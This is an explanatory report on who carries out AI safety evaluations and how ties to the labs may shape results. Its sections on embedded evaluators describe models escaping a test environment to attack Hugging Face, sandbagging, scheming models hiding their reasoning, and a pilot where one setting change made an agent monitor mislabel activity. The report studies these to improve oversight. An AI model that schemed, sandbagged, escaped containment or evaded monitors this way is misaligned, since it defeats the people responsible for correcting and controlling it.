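# What mixed academic and industry teams change in safety evaluation research

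## Who evaluates AI safety and how the kinds of team differ

A safety evaluation is a test or study of whether an AI model or system can cause, assist or fail to prevent harm. It usually covers a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The companies that develop these models, called labs, carry out safety evaluations, as do university researchers, nonprofits, consulting firms and government institutes. Some papers have authors from both a university and a lab.

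Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that the uses of these evaluations include deciding whether a model is ready to deploy and choosing which safeguards to ship with it. It also explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built. Anthropic is referring to tests of what a model tends to do in response to a request. Safety evaluations also include tests of what a model is capable of, such as whether it could help a beginner with dangerous laboratory work.

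### One evaluation from start to finish

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that gives the public guidance on their health, including how urgently to see a doctor. Two days later a team based mainly at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in enough detail to follow step by step, and another team could have chosen differently at nearly every point.

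The team first chose to test the finished product through its public web page, which is what patients use, although the page offers no control over settings such as the randomness of the answers. They chose to study the threat of undertriage, which means directing a patient to less urgent care than the case requires. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the case included a misleading remark about how serious the symptoms were, and whether it included obstacles such as limited insurance. This made 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, and 960 answers in all. Each answer had to be one letter, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

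The next step was to set the failure criterion, the rule that decides which model behaviours count as failures. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to independently assign each case its correct letter, or two neighbouring letters where both seemed reasonable. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Scoring was then mechanical, with any answer below D in a clear emergency counted as a failure.

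ChatGPT Health failed in 33 of 64 emergency answers (51.6%). These came from only four cases covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the team found no undertriage in 128 answers. The team had a reason to keep the two sets separate, since it ran the extra cases to find out where the failures stopped, and its abstract mentions both. But a team that pooled them would have reported 33 failures in 192 answers, about 17%.

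A second team, in Australia, later measured how much the format of such a test affects its results. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency cases, 17% of answers fell short of D with the original prompt. The figure was 50% when the researchers had the cases rewritten in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

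Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters, and they coded advice to be seen the same day, with instructions on when to go to the emergency department, as C. A physician reviewed 15 contested answers, and the physician's own view of the right level of care fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six. The tested models answered anew in each format, so the change may come partly from the advice and partly from the scoring. Neither paper lists an author from a lab, yet the measured failure rate changed by a factor of three, so a gap of that size between a lab's result and a university's would not by itself be evidence of the lab's influence.

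OpenAI also objected to the Mount Sinai study. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", and Medical Economics reported the company's argument that patients are supposed to use the product in conversation, with follow-up questions. OpenAI has an obvious interest in making this argument, but it has a point, because about 60% of the free answers in the Australian rerun made the advice depend on information the patient had not yet given.

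Evaluations of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, depend even more on the evaluator's choices. In guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI notes that the harness, the software around the model that stores its progress and retries failed actions, can determine whether a capability appears in the test. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) recommends treating every safety evaluation as an experiment under specific conditions and checking whether the measurement supports each published claim.

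### Null results and unfavourable results

Researchers use "negative" for both unfavourable and null results. An unfavourable result makes the tested model or its developer look worse, as the 51.6% did for ChatGPT Health. A null result means that researchers looked for an effect or a failure and did not find one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial found no statistically significant difference in how many people finished the core tasks, with 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of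 the internet group doing so (P = 0.759). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out an effect in either direction, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

That null result was fairly good news for the labs. A null result can also be unfavourable, as when a trial finds no benefit from a safeguard. Null and unfavourable results probably face different obstacles to publication. A journal may reject a null result as uninteresting whoever wrote it, whereas an unfavourable result mainly troubles the company whose model failed. The Mount Sinai study contains both kinds. Its null result was that Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of the patient's race or sex on the advice, although their data were compatible with a racial gap of up to 14 percentage points.

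### Sorting teams by employer

The simplest way to classify a team is by where its authors work, which a paper's title page usually lists. In an academic team, all the authors work at universities or other non-profit research bodies. In a lab team, they all work for AI companies, and a mixed team has at least one author from each side. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) applied nearly the same scheme to the papers behind 144 open safety datasets and found that academic teams were the largest group. *SafetyPrompts* itself came from a mixed team, with three authors at Bocconi University and one at the company Contextual AI.

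However, a title page does not show who pays for the work. A professor with a grant from a lab, a doctoral student on a lab's fellowship and a nonprofit that depends on donations from lab employees would all count as academic. Labs can also give advice along with funding. In guidance linked to its grants for research on user wellbeing, Anthropic advises researchers on how to validate their graders and suggests involving clinicians in cases on the border between pass and fail. The advice is sensible, but through it a lab can influence the failure criterion in a paper with no lab employees among its authors. Journals reveal some of these connections by requiring authors to declare recent employment, funding or co-authorship with a company, which this report calls a disclosable tie.

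Classifying papers by author employment can also overstate a lab's involvement. The one lab author on a mixed paper may have designed the whole test or only arranged free use of the model, and the paper counts as mixed either way.

### Outside evaluators and government institutes

Much of the best-documented testing comes from outside evaluators, which fit none of the three types well. These are nonprofits, firms or government institutes that test a lab's models without being part of the lab. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, a nonprofit that has begun to work with employee-like access to the company, along with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades labs on safety, reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model.

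Independence is hard to establish here too. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own equity in the company or depend on it financially. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors payment or free model use, some decline, and payment never depends on the result. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between industry and auditing. Some ties involve no payment by a lab. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

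A paper from METR would count as academic if papers were classified only by employer, because METR is a nonprofit. But METR works under different conditions from a university department. An outside evaluator that wants early access to a model usually signs a confidentiality agreement and depends on the developer to invite it back, while a professor who tests a public chatbot needs no invitation and answers to journals and a university. Findings about outside evaluators are therefore evidence about universities only by analogy. They can show how a contract or a deadline affects independent testers, but extending them to academics requires further argument.

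### Levels of access

An evaluator's findings depend partly on how much access the lab provides. The first level of access is the public chat product. Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products. The next level is the programming interface (API), which lets an evaluator's own software send prompts and adjust settings. The Australian team used APIs, partly because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region.

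Evaluators can go further by fine-tuning the model, which means training it on additional examples, and observing what changes. OpenAI fine-tuned its own open model, gpt-oss, to estimate how capable a malicious user could make it in areas such as biology. The company has also given some outside testers model versions without safeguards, including "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests. Refusals can otherwise hide what a model is able to do. Several organisations have received raw reasoning traces, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. These can expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

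A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine its behavior. An evaluator who has them can study the model's internal computations directly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this white-box access, as distinct from black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs. Other levels of access fall between the two. The paper groups fine-tuning with white-box access, but it also describes an arrangement in which evaluators can run any analysis without being able to copy the weights.

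The remaining levels concern the company more than the model. Usage logs record what real users asked and how the model responded. Internal documents cover topics such as training data and the lab's own test results, and staff can explain what the documents leave out. The levels are not strictly ordered, since a lab can show an evaluator its documents and withhold the weights. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat time as a separate dimension of access and note that the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

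A lab team can in principle use every level of access. An academic team without a special agreement can use the chat product, the API, and the weights of models whose developers publish them. A mixed team may get more access through its lab author, but the lab is not obliged to share everything with the co-authors.

### Why a difference need not come from affiliation

Comparing these teams means asking which models they test, what they can see, whether they publish null and unfavourable results, and whether a company affiliation changes what they count as a failure. Selection complicates all four comparisons, because teams choose their topics and partners, and labs choose which teams get access.

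In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that the leading companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing and what becomes public. Outside evaluations typically happen because a company opted in or paid for them. Evaluators who need private models depend on the companies for access, and one interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said "you have to stay on their good side". Companies may also deter researchers who use only public products, including some of the people most likely to find serious failures. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), terms of service often prohibit safety research and so threaten researchers with bans or legal action, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates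 signed an open letter asking for protection.

If mixed teams reported milder failures than academic teams, one explanation could be that the lab's researchers loosened the criterion for failure. The lab might also have chosen lenient partners or given access only to models it expected to do well, while its harshest critics might have preferred to work independently. The two groups might also have studied different threats. To separate these explanations, different kinds of team would need to test the same model for the same threat, with the same access and a failure criterion fixed in advance. Another way would be to track how the same researchers' work changed after they accepted funding from a lab.

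## The main views on working with the labs

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access to its non-public models or documents. The promises intensified an older dispute about how close evaluators should get to the companies they evaluate. Some people want evaluators inside the labs, some think closeness to a lab ruins evaluators, some would leave most of the work to the labs' own researchers, and some think everything depends on the contract. A few organisations hold more than one of these views.

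Most of the arguments concern embedded evaluators. They apply only partly to mixed teams, because the academic authors are usually paid by a university, and their salary does not depend on the result.

### Evaluators must work inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a fully trained model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three limits of this practice. Labs use their models internally long before releasing them, and a model with aims its developers did not intend could do damage in that period, for example by corrupting its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs and how staff respond to an alarm. Finally, models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so they may behave differently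 in tests than in use.

Apollo's example is a break-in from July 2026, when, during internal testing, OpenAI's models escaped the closed environment built to contain them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An evaluator who waited for the finished model would have been too late. But an embedded evaluator might not have prevented the break-in either, since OpenAI's own staff had at least as much access and failed to stop it.

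A more detailed argument concerns scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. According to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a scheming model must meet two conditions to escape detection. It must be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing blatant while its developers have effective oversight. Its reasoning must also be too opaque for researchers to work out how it would have acted in other circumstances. A model might meet both conditions at the end of training but fail one halfway through. If so, the copies a lab saves during training, called checkpoints, could reveal something the finished model conceals.

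Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test these intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and review the lab's decisions during training. Those decisions matter because they include repairs to the model. For example, a lab that notices alarming passages in a model's reasoning might train it on examples of nicer reasoning. One such repair may be sensible, but many of them come close to training the model to hide its reasoning, and nobody who sees only the finished model can tell how many there were.

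Apollo gives two main reasons for outsiders to look for scheming in a lab's training records, even though the lab already has them. First, a lab's staff study training mostly to fix problems that make the product worse, and well-hidden scheming would not make it worse in any way customers notice. Second, even a lab that looked hard and found nothing could not prove it to others, because the evidence is confidential. An independent evaluator could examine the evidence in private and publish only the conclusion.

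The weak point is the premise that scheming is much easier to detect in checkpoints taken during training. Apollo considers this likely but says it is very unsure, and that nobody has yet seen scheming models emerge in the wild. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has a stake in labs agreeing to them.

There is some direct evidence that working inside a lab exposes problems. The main example in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot from March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's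 infrastructure. The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many such flaws a remote evaluator with good documentation would have found.

Charnock and colleagues also argue for on-site work on grounds that should appeal to the labs. An evaluator who works remotely has to send credentials over the internet, and a thief who obtained them might steal the model's weights or remove its safeguards. A lab can show more to a visitor who uses a company laptop in a supervised room. The visitor can also question staff and follow up on surprises, which is slow and awkward to do remotely when the material is sensitive.

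The broadest statement of this view is *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want every frontier AI company to embed evaluators, with the access that senior employees have for comparable risk assessments. The evaluators would examine the models, any serious incidents and the company's training, deployment and oversight practices.

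### Independence comes first

Two months after the letter appeared, Bak-Coleman (2026), who studies industry influence on research, asked in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* who funds the Forum's members. Bak-Coleman mapped the ties between AI companies, charities and evaluators, and found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and staff move among all three. The chief executive of one member organisation, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme of a philanthropic fund.

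Bak-Coleman asks whether a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free from undue influence, a test taken from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. Under that policy, staff should imagine publishing every detail of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable person would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman does not accuse any evaluator of changing a result. To show how an outsider might answer, Bak-Coleman imagines the same arrangement in the oil industry, with BP and Shell in place of the labs, a charity called Carboniferous Giving, and evaluators called Cleaner Futures. Few readers would trust Cleaner Futures, even if every employee were honest and had sold their shares.

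METR offered a partial answer when it told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier labs. Curi also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety official who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. According to METR, Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That timing rules out one kind of conflict, but Bak-Coleman's test is about what outsiders would think, and some would still trust the investigation less. The map cannot show whether they would be right, because it records ties but has no data on whether evaluators with more ties report fewer failures.

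*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism, called industrial selection, by which ties to industry could matter without any misconduct. Suppose ten professors test chatbots with different but defensible methods, and a lab gives grants to the three whose methods tend to find the fewest failures, then doesn't interfere with their work. With more money, the three publish more, win better jobs and train more students, and after some years their methods become standard. The field has then moved towards the lab's preferred answer, even though every paper is honest.

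The evidence for this comes from other industries. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research showing that scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer, and that studies funded by makers of drugs and medical devices report higher effectiveness than other studies. These comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of which scientists get industry funding from the effect of pressure on those scientists, and they do not concern tests of AI models.

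In a closer example, academics worked with staff of Meta, the owner of Facebook, to study how its platforms affected the 2020 US election. One result was a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using Facebook. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if stopping had no effect, was 0.015, and researchers usually count anything below 0.05 as significant. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the figure rose to 0.076, so the team did not treat the effect as significant. Meta had used a threshold of 0.1 in internal research on benefits to well-being, and the election result would have met that threshold even after the correction. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and there is no evidence here that Meta asked for it. Still, an ordinary technical choice can decide whether a harm appears in the findings.

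Evaluators can also become dependent on a lab because they need to be invited back, even when the lab doesn't pay them. Charnock and colleagues, who favour embedding, warn that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the lab for future work or grow close to its staff. University researchers who rely on a lab's data for their next paper face a similar temptation. Charnock and colleagues add that a lab that decides case by case whether to invite a review may do so mainly when it expects a good result.

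The difficulty for this view is that the companies under study also control the data. A researcher who refuses all ties stays independent but may have little to examine beyond the public product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recognise this problem and look to journals, funders and governments to build stronger safeguards, so that good research depends less on what companies choose to share.

### The labs' own researchers are best placed

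The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, argues that outside assessments can complement a lab's internal safety work but cannot replace it, because internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they developed them. A White House official told Curi that companies have the most expertise in AI. Curi also reports that AI companies and safety officials consider lab employees well suited to evaluate what models can do.

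Critics of the labs accept much of this. Apollo Research concedes that developers have far more context and expertise for studying their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly build. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that companies are often uniquely positioned to detect harms caused by their products, because they know the product and hold the data. They add that technology companies have far larger research budgets than even the best-funded academic groups. That gap matters a great deal for safety evaluation, because a thorough test of an AI agent can require thousands of long runs on expensive computers.

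The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows the obstacles that outside researchers can face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, sent staff to OpenAI's offices. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six. OpenAI's employees would presumably have faced fewer of these obstacles.

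Hosting outsiders, who may need vetting, company devices and a supervised workspace, can also take time from engineers, security staff and lawyers who could be working on safety themselves. Qualified evaluators are scarce too, so each one who moves into a lab leaves other work undone. And the labs do publish findings that embarrass them, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it disclosed six new safety incidents. If a lab will find more problems than anyone else and report them, there is less reason to devote scarce resources to outsiders.

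Most of the doubt concerns that last condition. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Exxon's researchers predicted global warming with remarkable accuracy in the late 1970s, and that the company did not disclose their findings. A company can also use the knowledge that helps it discover harm to hide that harm. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the labs' disclosures are welcome but that relying on "their goodwill" is not enough.

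Apollo objects that labs have their greatest advantage over outsiders on problems they already want to solve, such as a model that cheats on its training tasks and so learns less. It argues that outsiders are most useful on problems that a lab has little commercial reason to look for. If Apollo is right, the labs' expertise is real but is weak evidence that they will apply it to the failures that matter most to everyone else.

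The labs hold that their own staff should do most of the evaluation and outsiders should check it. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors bring independent methods and fresh perspectives, and can be particularly helpful in specialised or classified areas where a lab lacks the data or expertise. OpenAI describes outside testing as a protection against "self-confirmation", the tendency of a team to find what it expects in its own work.

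### The terms matter more than the membership

A final group thinks the debate puts too much weight on who the evaluators are. In their view, a lab can influence an evaluation only through particular channels, and a written agreement can close many of them. Charnock and colleagues describe these channels in some detail.

Some recommend that the evaluator keep editorial control, the right to decide what a report says and whether to publish it. The lab would see a draft and could correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding merely because it makes the lab look bad. The evaluator would tell readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits on what a lab may remove.

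Other terms deal with the evaluator's career and friendships. A cooling-off period, during which an evaluator may not take a job at the lab, weakens the temptation to please a future employer. US law imposes a one-year cooling-off period on certain senior bank examiners. Rotating evaluators between reviews stops them from getting too comfortable with the people they assess. A promise by the lab not to sue over good-faith work removes another reason to soften a conclusion. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter adds that evaluators need reliable funding, even after an unflattering report.

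All of these terms have drawbacks. A new evaluator has to learn the lab's systems from the beginning, and a cooling-off period makes recruitment harder. Charnock and colleagues reject a ban on everyone with past ties to a lab, because so few people have the necessary skills. They would rather have evaluators disclose and manage their ties. Apollo Research already has a written rule to remove anyone from an evaluation if it considers them to have a financial interest in the organisation being tested.

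Several evaluators have adopted a common set of terms, the AEF-1 standard, and OpenAI has accepted some similar conditions in its pilots with four outside evaluators. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is allowed to explain publicly the limits of its work in its pilot. However, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

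This view's strength is that readers can check whether an evaluator had the right to publish without permission, even though they cannot see whether the evaluator felt pressure. Good terms also let people with useful knowledge take part, including former lab employees whom a strict test of independence would exclude.

The main weakness of relying on contracts is that the lab chooses its partner before the contract begins. Even if every chosen evaluator had full editorial control, industrial selection would operate just as well, because the lab would pick evaluators who did not need correcting. As a partial remedy, the letter's signatories propose embedding several organisations with different expertise and encouraging them to report where they disagree. That would help less if the lab chose all of them. Publication rights also do not guarantee that anyone acts on the findings. Apollo Research's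 *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their conclusions have little influence on the lab's decisions.

These terms fit embedded evaluators better than mixed teams. The letter demands that evaluators have full editorial control, but when a lab employee is a co-author, the lab's side normally has a say in every sentence. A mixed team could approximate this protection by giving its academic authors the final decision on the failure criterion and on publication, and by saying so in the paper. Otherwise, readers can't tell which side decided any disputed wording.

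### Where the views agree

The four camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Nobody disputes that the labs know the most about their own models. The labs' industry body accepts that outside assessment is useful, and the AI Evaluator Forum, in its letter, describes embedding as a complement to wider access for independent researchers, so neither wants a single kind of team to do everything. Those who favour embedding also take the threat to independence seriously. Charnock and colleagues worry that working closely with a lab for a long time could compromise evaluators, and suggest that peers outside the lab periodically review the evaluators' findings.

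Part of the remaining disagreement is about aims, and more data would not settle how to weigh them. Apollo mainly wants to discover dangerous behavior before it causes harm, and Bak-Coleman mainly wants evaluations that the public has good reason to trust. An embedded team could find more failures than anyone else and still look compromised to a reasonable outsider, while a university team with no ties to the labs could earn the public's trust but miss the most dangerous failure because it never saw the model involved.

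### The cruxes

The rest of the dispute turns on matters of fact, and different answers would favour different views.

1. Does collaboration change which models get tested? Apollo's argument requires that teams with a lab partner actually reach unreleased models and intermediate checkpoints. If mixed teams mostly test the same public models as everyone else, they bear the risks of a close relationship without its main benefit. It also matters whether labs steer their partners towards models and dangers that they expect to look good.

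2. Does it change what evaluators see? Access helps only if it leads to findings that an outsider would have missed, as METR's work at Anthropic apparently did. The strongest evidence would come from two teams examining the same system, one from inside and one from outside. If the insiders found little more, the case for embedding would weaken. If the lab's own staff still found far more than either, that would support leaving most of the work to them.

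3. Does it change which results the public learns about? Answering this means comparing what teams found with what they released, and unpublished results usually leave no trace. Study plans registered in advance would help, as would leaked documents. A lab that regularly published its worst results would weaken the argument that outsiders must be there to report them.

4. Does it change what counts as a failure? If teams with and without lab ties set much the same criteria for the same danger, the worry about a lab's influence would lose some of its force. If the teams with ties were consistently more lenient, that would support Bak-Coleman, whether the labs had swayed those teams or had simply chosen lenient ones.

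5. Can contracts protect independence? One useful sign would be evaluators with written publication rights releasing findings that a lab disliked and then receiving another invitation. If labs quietly dropped such evaluators, the rights would protect a single report and do little for the next one. Even a good record on this point would leave open how the labs chose those evaluators in the first place.

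## What publication records show about the three kinds of team

The largest body of evidence on how the three kinds of team differ is the record of who wrote which papers. Author lists can show how common each kind of team is, which topics it writes about and how often other researchers cite it, but not whether a team tested a current or outdated model, or what it found and never published. Most of the larger counts cover AI research in general, and only a few are limited to safety.

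### Who makes safety datasets

Röttger and colleagues' review of 144 open safety datasets provides the most direct count. A safety dataset is typically a collection of prompts that researchers give a model so they can score its answers. Academic teams produced 69 of the datasets (48%), mixed teams produced 45 (31%), and teams working entirely in industry produced 30 (21%). The total includes 112 datasets intended only for evaluation. The review's cut-off date was 17 December 2024, so it leaves out the past two years of a fast-growing field, in which 59 of the 144 datasets were published in 2024 alone.

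Of the 75 datasets with at least one industry author, 45 also had an academic one, so collaboration was normal for the companies. Meta contributed to 13 datasets, Anthropic to nine, Microsoft to seven and Google to six, while Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, contributed to 15 each. The industry group also includes firms other than the AI labs, such as Lakera, a security company that collected prompts from public competitions to trick chatbots.

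The reviewers' search method also affects the numbers, because it favours datasets that people in the field already talk about. They began with 44 datasets they already knew, added 51 that other researchers suggested after seeing the list online, and found the last 49 by following references. They had good reason to avoid a keyword search, which returned thousands of results and still missed relevant work.

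A bigger limitation is that the count includes only datasets anyone can download, while labs do much of their testing with private data. Röttger and colleagues examined the releases of 29 leading models. Developers had reported safety results for 16 of them, and 11 of those 16 releases relied at least partly on undisclosed datasets. Companies working alone publish only 21% of the open datasets, but they may do a far larger share of all safety evaluation.

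For comparison, the second row of this table covers AI research as a whole. It sums figures for 2021 to 2024 from Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), who collected AI papers from the preprint server arXiv and used a language model to classify each paper by its authors' institutions.

| | Academic only | Mixed | Industry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open safety datasets, 2018–2024 (Röttger and colleagues) | 69 (48%) | 45 (31%) | 30 (21%) |
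| AI preprints with known affiliations, 2021–2024 (Maganur and Kejriwal) | 36,410 (63%) | 16,749 (29%) | 4,672 (8%) |

Mixed teams have about the same share in both rows, but companies working alone produced a much larger share of the safety datasets than of AI preprints. Part of that gap may come from the classification, because Maganur and Kejriwal could not identify the institutions behind about 30% of the preprints from those years. But when they checked samples of the unidentified papers by hand, most were academic, so the true industry share of preprints is unlikely to be much higher than 8%.

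Papers with unidentified affiliations matter more for trends. Among papers with known affiliations, the number of mixed ones grew by 16% from 2024 to 2025. When Maganur and Kejriwal reassigned the unidentified papers in proportion to their hand-checked samples, the estimate rose to 48%. Each year's sample had only 50 papers, and most of the difference between the two estimates comes from finding 10 mixed papers in the 2024 sample and 15 in the 2025 sample.

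Maganur and Kejriwal also found that the share of mixed papers was well below what chance would predict in every major subfield they examined. They calculated how many mixed papers would appear if authors teamed up at random, because larger teams are more likely to include both academics and company researchers. If academics make up a share *p* of all authors and company researchers make up the rest, the chance that a paper with *k* authors is mixed is 1 − *p*^*k* − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 80% academics, for example, 59% of four-author papers would be mixed.

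Describing collaboration as "suppressed" goes further than the result allows. People mostly write papers with colleagues from their own institution, so the same calculation would probably show less collaboration than expected between any two universities. The result does suggest that mixed teams are a selected group, and whatever brings their members together, such as a former supervisor or a shared interest, could also affect their findings.

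### How the counting rule changes the answer

The 45 mixed datasets can be counted only because Röttger and colleagues put them in a separate group. In *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, Färber and Tampakis (2023) instead put every paper with a company author in the company group. They found that these papers received significantly more citations than purely academic ones, but their comparison cannot show whether this was true of mixed papers alone. Under their rule, 75 of the safety datasets would count as company work and 69 as academic, so companies would appear to have produced the most datasets, even though purely academic teams are the largest of the three groups.

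A third rule divides credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to compare five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. It identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025.

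Fractional counting splits credit for a paper equally among its authors and assigns each share to the author's institution. Suppose a paper has four authors, two at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at a university outside the sample. OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and Stanford for a quarter, and the last quarter isn't counted. If the paper has 100 citations, OpenAI gets 50 and Stanford 25. This prevents a university from getting full credit for a paper when it contributed only one of 30 authors.

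But fractional counting also hides mixed teams. If two OpenAI employees and two Stanford professors write two papers together, each institution is credited with half of each paper, or one paper in total. Each would also be credited with one paper if the employees had written one alone and the professors had written the other. The totals could therefore be the same whether everyone in a field collaborated or nobody did. Strauss and colleagues can use their totals to compare companies with universities, but not to study what happens when the two work together.

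The adjustment reduced the universities' safety papers from 795 to 438 and the companies' from 383 to 255. Even the unadjusted figures have no separate group for mixed papers, since 795 and 383 add up to exactly 1,178. In a footnote, Strauss and colleagues report finding "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the two groups, but they did not explore it. This is compatible with mixed teams producing 31% of safety datasets, because a paper by a Google employee and an Oxford professor would not count as co-authorship between these companies and these universities.

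Publication counts also depend on whether they credit every institution on a paper or only the one that led the work. A 2026 tally found 2,328 AI safety papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three major machine learning conferences. Google DeepMind led 42 of them, placing third behind MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, with 48, and Mila, a Canadian research institute, with 46. When every institution with an author on a paper was credited, the industry labs dominated, with Google DeepMind on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

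The first number is better for judging who sets the direction of research, and the second for judging how many papers a lab could have influenced. The other 65 Google DeepMind papers probably include many by mixed teams led by somebody outside the company, possibly at another company in some cases. The tally also used a looser standard for training programmes, which could get credit for leading a paper that mentioned them only in its acknowledgements.

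The tally covers much more than evaluation. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and put 657 under interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It put only 286 under red-teaming, in which researchers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and 55 under tests of dangerous capabilities. The labs' share of the 341 papers in these last two categories could be quite different from their share of all the papers.

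### What companies and universities write about

Strauss and colleagues used language models to sort the safety papers into eight categories. Companies concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Universities focused far more on ethics and bias, including whether a model treats people differently according to race or income. Safety made up about 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities', so the companies did not neglect safety overall.

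Strauss and colleagues were most concerned about harms that appear after a model reaches the public. They searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words related to these harms. After fractional counting, universities had 53 papers on medical uses and companies had nine. Universities also had 53 papers on misinformation, and companies had eight. The universities published about 2.3 times as many papers overall, so their greater output explains only part of these gaps.

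Relative to total output, however, companies published on accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, at about twice the universities' rate, with 24 papers to the universities' 28. They have a commercial reason to study accuracy, because customers notice when a model invents facts. Papers in all the areas searched made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues present this mainly as a failing of the companies, but the universities did only slightly better.

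The team's peer-reviewed article, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), attributes the companies' declining focus on deployed systems to commercial pressure and concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). The counts fit that explanation but also a simpler one. Alignment research often requires control over a model's training, which companies have, whereas anyone can test a public chatbot for bias. Two groups with the same values might therefore still divide the work this way.

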